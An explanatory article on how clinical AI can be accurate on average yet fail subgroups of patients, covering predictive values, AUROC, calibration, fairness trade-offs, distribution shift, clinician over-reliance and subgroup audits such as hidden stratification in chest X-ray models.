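# Why clinical AI can be accurate on average and still fail particular patients and clinicians

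## What clinical AI systems do and how their accuracy is measured

Clinical AI is software that uses information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a typed question, to produce a finding, a risk estimate or text relevant to the patient's care. Developers build it by fitting a model to data from past patients or, for language models, to very large collections of text. They usually judge it by its aggregate performance, a single score computed over all the cases in a test. That score can be good even when the system does badly on the patients who most need it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already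 had a chest drain (the tube used to treat the condition) and 0.77 for patients without one. The patients without a drain most needed detection, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. But four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the treated cases dominated the overall score.

A subgroup is a set of patients or cases that share a feature, such as having or not having a drain. Age, disease subtype and scanner make also define subgroups.

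### Types of system

A 2026 review of 54 studies, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, sorts clinical AI into perceptive, predictive and conversational systems. In hospitals, these are roughly image readers, risk scores and language models.

Image-reading systems look for signs of disease in scans, X-rays, tissue slides or heart tracings. Some mark suspicious spots for the radiologist. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) describes others that reorder the queue before any clinician has looked, or interpret the image with no clinician reviewing it. The effect of a miss depends on which of these the system does. If a marking tool misses a bleed, the radiologist still reads the scan. If a queueing tool misses it, the scan waits its ordinary turn, and if an autonomous reader misses it, there may be no second look. Most authorised devices belong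 to radiology. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of those granted from 2023 onwards. These are permissions to sell, with updated versions counted separately, so they don't measure how many hospitals use the devices.

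Risk scores are calculated from data in the electronic health record, such as age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs given. The clinician receives the score, or an alert when it passes a set level. According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to estimate what would happen to inpatients. Most of these hospitals checked models for accuracy and bias, but fewer checked all or most of their models. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used example from the health-record company Epic Systems, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction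 Model*.

Image reading and alerting overlap. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classes a device as decision support if its main output is a notification, even if its input is a scan.

Language models produce text. Doctors mostly use AI for paperwork and reading. The American Medical Association's (AMA) *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports how doctors used it in a 2026 survey: 39% to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% to help with diagnosis. TechTarget, reporting on the same survey, puts the overall share of users at 72% rather than more than 80%, but the two accounts agree on the figures by task, so those are more certain. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals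 had built generative AI into the health record in 2024. Language models can also advise the public without a clinician in between. People who describe symptoms to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, may get advice on how soon to seek care.

### Measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs an alert on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition the alert is meant to detect. "Healthy" here means only that a patient does not have that condition.

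| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the system flags, which in this example is 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, which is 855 of 950, or 90%. A nurse who receives an alert also needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The PPV here is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false even though sensitivity and specificity are both at least 80%.

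Overall accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly, is 895 in 1,000, or 89.5%. A system that never raised an alert would score higher, at 95%, but would miss every ill patient. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians and researchers, gives this as a reason to distrust overall accuracy wherever a condition is rare. Predictive values are also limited because they change with the prevalence of the disease. On a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%.

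All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which a system raises an alert or calls a case positive. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. The right level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is a medical judgement. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between extensive and conservative surgery. Operating extensively at any probability of 10% or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. In general, a threshold *t* implies a willingness to accept up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false positives per true positive, which is 19 at a threshold of 5% and 1.5 at 40%. Clinicians from different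 countries, asked what threshold they would defend, gave answers ranging from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would therefore have extensive surgery at some of these thresholds and conservative surgery at others.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most common single figure in the literature, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The 50 ill and 950 healthy patients in the table make 47,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the ill patient had the higher score in 42,750 of them (a tie counts as half). Only the order of the scores matters. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

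Statisticians disagree about whether AUROC misleads when a condition is rare. Its critics say that it can be high even when most alerts are false. Van Calster's group reply that it correctly measures how well a model separates ill from healthy patients at any prevalence. They say the mistake is to judge a model's usefulness by its AUROC, since no cut-off marks a model as useful. They want it reported beside other measures, including net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, with the weight set by the alert threshold. If the alert in the table used a threshold of 10%, each false positive would count as one-ninth of a true positive, and the net benefit would be 40 − 95/9, or about 29 net true positives per 1,000 patients. The group's reply is statistically sound, but it does not remove the practical problem that a buyer who sees only an AUROC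 cannot tell how many false alerts the staff will receive.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should turn out to have the condition. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on two million patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20% or more, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have qualified under QRISK2-2011 and 206 under NICE Framingham.

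The weakest form of calibration requires only that the mean predicted risk match the overall rate of the outcome, so a model can meet it while overestimating risk in the young and underestimating it in the old. The strictest form requires correct risks for every combination of patient characteristics, which the 2019 paper calls utopian. In practice, a model is known to be well calibrated only for the groups in which someone has checked.

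A language model that writes advice usually doesn't produce a score that can be ranked or a threshold that can be adjusted, so researchers give it written cases and compare each reply with the answer clinicians have agreed on. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 replies. The most important error in such a test is under-triage, which is advice to seek less urgent care than the case requires. It corresponds to the ten missed patients in the table.

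### From data entry to treatment

None of these measures covers everything that has to go right before a patient benefits. With the sepsis model, for example, a nurse enters an emergency department patient's pulse and blood pressure, and the laboratory returns a blood count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model uses the patient's record to calculate a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the health system, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment. The clinician may or may not examine the patient or order fluids and antibiotics.

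Missing inputs can make a model's scores unreliable. During a patient's first hour in hospital, the blood count is often missing, and without it the scores vary so much that Epic advises disregarding them. Wong and colleagues followed that advice when they tested the model at four US health systems, so their accuracy figures exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that met the definition within that hour and had no blood count yet.

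The recorded outcome used for training and testing can also be wrong. Tuttle and colleagues dated sepsis from when clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organ-failure score had risen, the same definition Epic used to develop the model. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would have no such orders and would be counted as not having sepsis. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one that matters.

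The patient may also differ from those on whom the model was built. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, an opinion piece by Reddy, a radiology trainee, lists the usual sources in imaging as differences in scanners, imaging protocols, patients and disease frequency. A model built at a university hospital that sees many severe cases will tend to overestimate risk at a regional hospital that sees few. Shift can also occur over time within the same hospital. Over about a decade, European fertility clinics moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more. Van Calster and colleagues give this as an example of a change that can make a model predicting live births poorly calibrated, even when the software has no fault.

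A correct score may still arrive too late, or reach someone who cannot act on it. At the four health systems in the sepsis study, the typical true alert came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis, depending on the site. Two hours is little time if the doctor is with another patient. Lee and Youn note that the FDA may class a tool for sorting urgent scans under radiology although emergency physicians or neurologists act on it. A study of how radiologists respond to such a tool would then leave out the doctors who act on it.

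The user then has to decide how much weight to give the output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite other evidence to the contrary. A doctor might send a feverish patient home because no alert has fired, or treat a healthy patient because one has. The opposite mistake, failing to use correct advice, is called under-reliance. One cause is alert fatigue, in which clinicians become less responsive to alerts because most of them are false or unhelpful. Hospitals try to limit this fatigue by muting further alerts for some hours after the first, but a false alarm in the morning can then suppress a true one in the afternoon.

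European device law classifies software partly by whether it informs or drives a clinical decision. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law bases this distinction on the manufacturer's stated purpose, even though a system's actual influence depends on how people use it. For example, a tool sold as a source of information may in effect make the decision on a busy night shift.

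Even accurate advice that a clinician follows can leave the patient no better off. For example, a sepsis alert adds nothing if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, states that a prediction improves care only if it changes a decision, reduces uncertainty, saves time, prevents an error or helps the patient understand.

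### What different studies can observe

Researchers who apply a model to stored records can check its scores on hundreds of thousands of patients, but they learn nothing about what staff would have done with those scores. The same limit applies when a model runs silently in a live hospital, as in the sepsis study by Tuttle and colleagues, where clinical teams never saw the scores. External validation, which means testing on patients from places or periods not used to build the model, can reveal distribution shift. Written cases let researchers vary one detail at a time, but the descriptions are tidier than those frightened patients give. To study automation bias, experimenters can deliberately show clinicians wrong advice. However, volunteers may behave differently from doctors on a ward, a problem that Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon call the laboratory effect in *Improving Medical AI Safety by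 Addressing Hidden Stratification*. Observers in a clinic can see when alerts arrive late or are ignored, but they rarely know what would have happened without the system. A randomised trial compares care with and without the system, so it measures the combined effect of every step, but its main result is still an average over patients, and a disappointing result does not by itself show which step failed. Incident reports describe harm to particular people, usually without recording how often the same system worked.

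## How an average can hide a failure: the arithmetic

A system can fail a group of patients badly while its overall score stays high, and simple sums are enough to show how.

### Subgroups and weighted averages

Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities in the subgroups. Each subgroup's weight is its share of the ill patients:

overall sensitivity = s₁ × Se₁ + s₂ × Se₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of ill patients who belong to the first subgroup, and Se₁ is the system's sensitivity in that subgroup.

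In an invented screening example, 950 of 1,000 cancers are a common, slow-growing type and 50 are a rare, aggressive type. The system finds 96% of the common cancers (912) and 40% of the aggressive ones (20). Its overall sensitivity is 93.2% (932 of 1,000), but it misses 30 of the 50 aggressive cancers, which are the most likely to kill.

If the model missed all 50 aggressive cancers, its overall sensitivity would still be 91.2%. An update can therefore look like an improvement while making things worse for patients with aggressive disease. For example, if a new version finds 98% of the common cancers but only 10% of the aggressive ones, overall sensitivity rises to 93.6%.

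Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that serious disease is usually rarer than mild disease, so an average tends to give serious cases too little weight. They also examined a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. If it had missed every subtle fracture, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

Reporting the rare group separately helps only if the test set contains enough of its members. With the invented mix above, a test set of 100 cancers would include five aggressive ones. If the system found two of them, the estimated sensitivity would again be 40%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true sensitivities compatible with that result) would run from 12% to 77%. If it found 20 out of 50, the interval would still run from 28% to 54%. The weights in the average also depend on what the evaluators count.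 If they count every prediction a sepsis model makes, a patient who stays ten days has ten times the weight of one who stays a day.

AUROC is also an average, but over pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and the two can come from different subgroups. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 old patients, 300 of them ill, and 1,000 young patients, 10 of them ill. If a score gives every old patient the same high value and every young patient the same low one, its AUROC over all 2,000 patients is 0.78, because most ill patients are old and most healthy ones are young. Within either age group its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, so a doctor on a geriatric ward would learn nothing from it.

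### Prevalence and predictive value

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the PPV from the sensitivity (Se), the specificity (Sp) and the prevalence (p):

PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The top line is the rate of true alerts and the bottom line is the rate of all alerts. An invented alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94% gives these results on two wards of 10,000 patients each:

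| | Prevalence 3.5% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 350 | 100 |
| True alerts | 210 | 60 |
| False alerts | 579 | 594 |
| PPV | 27% | 9% |

The second ward has about as many false alerts as the first, because nearly everyone on both wards is healthy, but it has less than a third as many true alerts. Staff on the first ward see about three false alerts for each true one, and staff on the second see about ten. If the hospital pooled the two wards, it would report a PPV of 19%, which is lower than the first ward's PPV and higher than the second's.

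The AUROC can be the same in both wards, because it does not depend on the proportion of patients who are ill. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote one figure for both.

This calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, as textbooks usually do. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but acknowledges that they can vary indirectly with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) argues that the variation is often large enough to matter. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the line between ill and healthy. It will therefore make more errors in a population with many borderline patients than in one made up of the very sick and the very well.

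In their hypothetical example, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. One report compared hospital patients who had infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. At the 10% prevalence the doctor expects, these figures imply a PPV of 78%. A second report tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which imply a PPV of 50% at the same prevalence. A doctor who relied on the first report and corrected only for prevalence would be far too confident in a positive result.

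In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity when used in a population with less disease. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Bayes' rule is still the right place to start, but a hospital whose patients have milder disease than the vendor's should expect the other measures, including AUROC, to change as well.

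### One threshold, different scores

Beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs, slow the pulse. Suppose a sepsis score depends partly on the pulse, and patients who take beta-blockers score 10 points lower than other patients, whether or not they have sepsis. Scores for patients with sepsis and for those without each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the hospital raises an alert at 50.

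| | No beta-blocker | Beta-blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of ill patients | 60 | 50 |
| Mean score of healthy patients | 40 | 30 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ill patients missed | 16% | 50% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 16% | 2% |

The AUROCs are equal because the ill and the healthy are 20 points apart in both groups. But the alert misses half of the septic patients who take beta-blockers and only a sixth of those who don't. A subgroup analysis that compared AUROCs would not show this difference.

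If the hospital lowered the threshold to 40 for patients on beta-blockers, both groups would have the same error rates. Lowering it to 40 for everyone would flag half of the healthy patients who do not take the drug. Separate thresholds make sense here because a score of 45 means a higher risk of sepsis in a patient on beta-blockers than in one who is not.

A group can also score lower because its members really are at lower risk, and then the case for separate thresholds is weaker. If the scores are accurate risks, a single threshold applies the same trade-off between false and true positives to every group. Error rates will still usually differ, because they depend on how many patients in each group lie just above or below the threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues for this reason that false positive rates can be a misleading measure of fairness. In its example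 of pretrial detention, making the risk scores for black defendants less predictive, until their AUROC fell to 0.57, would bring their false positive rate level with that of white defendants at a fixed threshold. But the black defendants detained would no longer be the riskiest ones.

### Calibration and equal error rates

A hospital might want a score that is calibrated in every patient group and also makes errors equally often in every group. In general it cannot have both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions, which in medical terms are as follows:

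- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Ill patients have the same average score in each group.
- Healthy patients have the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (prevalence).

The proof rests on one consequence of calibration: the scores in a group add up to the number of ill patients in it. Write *p* for a group's prevalence, *y* for the average score of its ill patients and *x* for the average score of its healthy patients. The average score over the whole group must then equal the prevalence:

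(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = p(1 − y)/(1 − p)

Suppose ill patients have an average score of 0.6 in each of two groups. If the prevalence is 20% in one group and 10% in the other, healthy patients must average 0.10 in the first and 0.044 in the second. The healthy patients' averages can be equal only if the prevalences are equal or if *y* is 1, in which case *x* is 0 and the score is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

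Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a parallel result for scores with a threshold. She starts from an identity that holds for any test:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different prevalences, their false positive rates must differ. In an invented example, a test has a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. In the first group, 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. The test raises 160 true alerts and 160 false ones, so it flags 20% of the 800 healthy patients. In the second group, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The test raises 80 true alerts and 80 false ones, so it flags 8.9% of the 900 healthy patients.

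People often shorten the two results to the claim that, when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates in all groups. This is accurate for a system that outputs only yes or no, but it needs qualifying for a graded score. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can have different PPVs in two groups at the same threshold. Its error rates at that threshold could then happen to match, though the average scores of ill patients or of healthy patients would still differ between the groups.

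Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data had reoffended, equal predictive values made some gap in error rates unavoidable. Kleinberg and colleagues say the same conflict arises in medical testing, since many conditions are more common in some groups than in others.

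Not every gap follows from the theorem. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that sensitivity and PPV can both be equal across groups with different base rates if the false positive rates may differ. A hospital that cares most about missed disease can therefore aim for equal sensitivity and accept more false alarms in one group. The mathematics does not require a system to find 96% of common cancers but 40% of aggressive ones.

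### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

The calculations so far describe a system at one place and time. Distribution shift changes the numbers used in them. If X is the information a model receives, such as an image or a set of blood results, and Y is the outcome, then P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y) is the prevalence, P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among the ill and among the healthy.

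**Covariate shift** means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a model may be moved to a hospital with older patients, where a person of a given age with given results runs the same risk as before. The model can still do worse there. Suppose it classifies 95% of patients under 65 correctly and 80% of older ones. Its overall accuracy is 93.5% at a hospital where 90% of patients are under 65, but 86% at one where only 40% are. Overall accuracy falls because more of the patients are older, even though accuracy within each age group is the same. Some patients may also be unlike any in the training data, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) warns that nothing guarantees the model's performance on them.

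**Prevalence shift** means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Developers often train a model on a set in which half the patients are ill, because a representative set would contain too few ill patients to learn from. If a clinic then uses the model for screening at a prevalence of 5%, the disease looks the same on scans as it did in training, but the predicted risks are far too high. If the clinic knows the new prevalence, it can correct them by multiplying each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds (5 to 95) to the old ones (1 to 1). A predicted risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of about 0.21 to 1, or a risk of about 17%.

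**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and outcome. Two hospitals might label the same image of a borderline skin lesion differently, one as cancer and the other as benign. A new treatment could also cause concept shift if blood results that once meant a 30% risk of death now mean 15%. Castro and colleagues call differences in labelling annotation shift. They see no clear statistical remedy for it without assumptions about what caused the change, and suggest that experts may have to relabel some of the data.

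The definitions overlap because prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), as the fall from 80% to 17% shows. The term "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes in P(Y|X) that remain after allowing for prevalence.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify the change caused by a new scanner. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) both list it as a cause of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues treat it separately, as acquisition shift, because only the way the machine records the patients' anatomy has changed. Their distinction is more useful to a hospital, since engineers can sometimes correct for differences between machines by adjusting resolution and brightness, but they can't use such adjustments to replace training data on a type of patient the dataset lacks.

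*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a way to identify which shift has occurred. The software first checks whether the new images differ from the old ones. If they do, it estimates the new prevalence and adjusts the comparison for it. If the difference then disappears, the software attributes the shift to prevalence. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed, and a further check on the model's outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too. A pure concept shift leaves the images and scores unchanged, so the hospital can detect it only with new outcome data.

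### A clinician working with an AI

When a clinician makes the final decision, the AI's error rate is only one of the numbers that matter. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide assisted decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. The final decision is wrong if the person accepts wrong advice or overrides right advice. With *e* for the AI's error rate, *w* for the rate at which the clinician accepts wrong advice and *v* for the rate at which the clinician spoils right advice, this gives:

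team error = e × w + (1 − e) × v

Suppose *e* is 4%, *w* is 70% and *v* is 2%, and a clinician working alone errs in 10% of cases (all four values are invented). In 10,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 400, and the clinician accepts 280 of those errors. The AI is right in the other 9,600, and the clinician wrongly overrides it in 192 of them. The total is 472 errors, or 4.7%, less than half of the 1,000 the clinician would have made alone. But in the 400 cases where the AI is wrong, the final decision is wrong 70% of the time.

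If the clinician's unaided error rate in those 400 cases was also 10%, the advice raised the number of errors from 40 to 280. The 240 extra errors affected patients whom an unaided clinician would have diagnosed correctly. The overall error rate still fell, because the advice prevented 768 errors in other cases.

The team in this example also does slightly worse than the AI alone, whose error rate is 4%. The clinician corrects 120 of the AI's mistakes but overrides 192 of its correct answers. With *w* at 70%, the team would do better than the AI alone only if the clinician overrode fewer than 1.25% of its correct answers.

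The accuracy of a person working with an AI depends on which advice the person follows, as well as how often they follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases and a user who follows it in two-thirds. Together they are right every time if the user overrides only wrong advice, but in only a third of cases if the user overrides only right advice.

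Average accuracy can improve even when people get worse at catching an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, as well as the combined advice. They followed right advice more often than the other participants (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, their overall accuracy was about two percentage points higher, although that difference was too small to be statistically conclusive. The participants were not judging clinical cases, but the same arithmetic would apply on a ward.

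The formula assumes only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects the wrong one arrives at the right one. Diagnosis often has many possible answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical users who can tell perfectly when an AI is right, and who solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. With the AI, one user reaches 82% accuracy and the other 55%, because they differ in skill. When there are more than two possible answers, *w* has to include every case in which wrong advice is followed by a wrong decision, even if the clinician rejected the advice.

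The rates *w* and *v* are also averages over clinicians. A *w* of 70% could come from junior doctors who accept 90% of wrong advice and senior doctors who accept 50%, if each group handles half the cases. The rates also change when the software improves. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on automation that performs well. Suppose a new version halves the AI's error rate to 2% and *w* rises to 95%. Team error falls to 3.9%, but the clinician now catches only one in twenty of the AI's mistakes.

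The calculation of extra harm also assumed that the AI's mistakes fall on cases of ordinary difficulty for the clinician. If the same cases are hard for both, the unaided clinician might have been wrong in half of those 400 cases, and the advice would have added 80 errors instead of 240. The AI would then cause less extra harm, but the clinician would also be less able to notice its mistakes, so *w* is probably higher than a test with easy cases would suggest.

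In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure how often a language model and clinicians err on the same cases before adopting the model. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 80, the model alone in 60 and both in 15. The clinician is therefore wrong in 95 cases overall and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, roughly half the number in the audit. They note that two models can each be 90% accurate while one fails where clinicians fail and the other catches what clinicians miss. A hospital that compared the models on accuracy alone would miss this difference. In breast screening, they report, lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

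*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) derives a limit on how strongly two decision-makers' errors can be correlated before combining their answers stops helping. In its example, two radiologists are each 75% accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, probably no rule based on their confidence can improve on either of them, while a correlation of 0.4 leaves room for improvement.

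Errors that are independent in a silent test may become correlated once the clinician and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model answered first, and in 48% when it answered after the clinician.

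## Audits of test data by patient group

To audit a model by patient group, researchers run it once on a test set with known outcomes. They then divide the cases by a recorded feature such as sex, age or type of scan, calculate measures such as sensitivity and specificity within each group, and compare each group with the rest. The audit does not change the model, so anyone who has the model's outputs, the outcomes and the recorded features can do it.

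Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, audited a model they had trained to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. These are some of their results:

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 22,281 | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| Men | 13,134 | 88% | 48% | 94% |
| Women | 9,127 | 87% | 46% | 93% |
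| White patients | 12,635 | 87% | 43% | 94% |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 83% | 60% | 89% |

The model is less accurate for black patients than for white patients. It is more sensitive for black patients, detecting 60% of their enlarged hearts compared with 43% for white patients, but it also raises more false alarms for them. An auditor has to decide whether missed cases or false alarms matter more before saying which group the model serves worse.

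This kind of audit is possible only if someone has recorded the features that define the groups. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* recommends that developers label the relevant subsets in a test set and keep the information that identifies them. It describes testing on subsets as an important requirement for FDA approval. But little of this information reaches the public. Bissoto's group cite a review of approved AI devices in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age subgroups.

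### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Hidden stratification is poor performance on a subgroup that is not labelled in the test data and so is not reported separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the problem in a 2019 preprint of a paper published in 2020. They pointed out that a single label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some near its edge. A model can do badly on one of these types without anyone noticing, because they are all labelled "lung cancer" in the test data. They tried three ways of finding such subgroups.

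In schema completion, an expert lists the subtypes in advance and labels each test case by subtype. A radiologist did this for the hip-fracture model discussed earlier. The labels showed that the model was weak on subtle fractures and on cervical fractures, which are breaks through the neck of the thigh bone. It found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, although its overall AUROC was 0.994. This method cannot reveal a subtype that the expert did not think of.

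In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. When a radiologist did this for the collapsed-lung model, many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, and found the gap in AUROC described earlier. The PPV was also different, at 90% with a drain and 60% without one. Error auditing doesn't need a list of subtypes, but it depends on what the expert happens to notice. A rare subtype may also contribute too few mistakes to form a visible pattern.

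The third way is clustering, in which software groups images that the model represents similarly. The researchers used a simple version called k-means and picked pairs of clusters with very different error rates. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. Clustering worked less well on a set of limb X-rays, where metal hardware such as plates and screws appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

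Oakden-Rayner's group proposed four causes of poor performance in a subgroup: the subgroup is rare, its signs are subtle, its labels are unreliable, or the model relies on a shortcut that is absent in the subgroup. The chest drain is a shortcut because it predicts the label "collapsed lung" without being a sign of the disease. The limb X-rays illustrate unreliable labels. Degenerative joint disease was common, at 43% of cases, but the labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. The model's AUROC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall.

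Rarity alone did not cause failure in that dataset. Only 11% of cases showed metal hardware, but the model's AUROC for them was 0.98, presumably because metal is easy to see. Most of the weak subgroups had more than one of the four causes, and the researchers did not vary the causes separately, so their results cannot show how much each contributes.

An audit also has to consider whether a gap in performance matters to patients. The researchers thought the limb result probably didn't, since degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. They were far more worried about the result for collapsed lungs without a drain.

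### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

The best-known audit of medical images by demographic group is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models on three public American datasets and on the three combined, a total of 707,626 images. Each model predicted particular diseases and a "no finding" label, which means the X-ray shows no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients the model labels "no finding". If software used these labels to sort a radiologist's queue, as the researchers imagined, these patients would wait longest.

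In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three datasets that records race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In the third dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses under study there, and the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80, so this exception is weak evidence for or against the pattern in the other two datasets.

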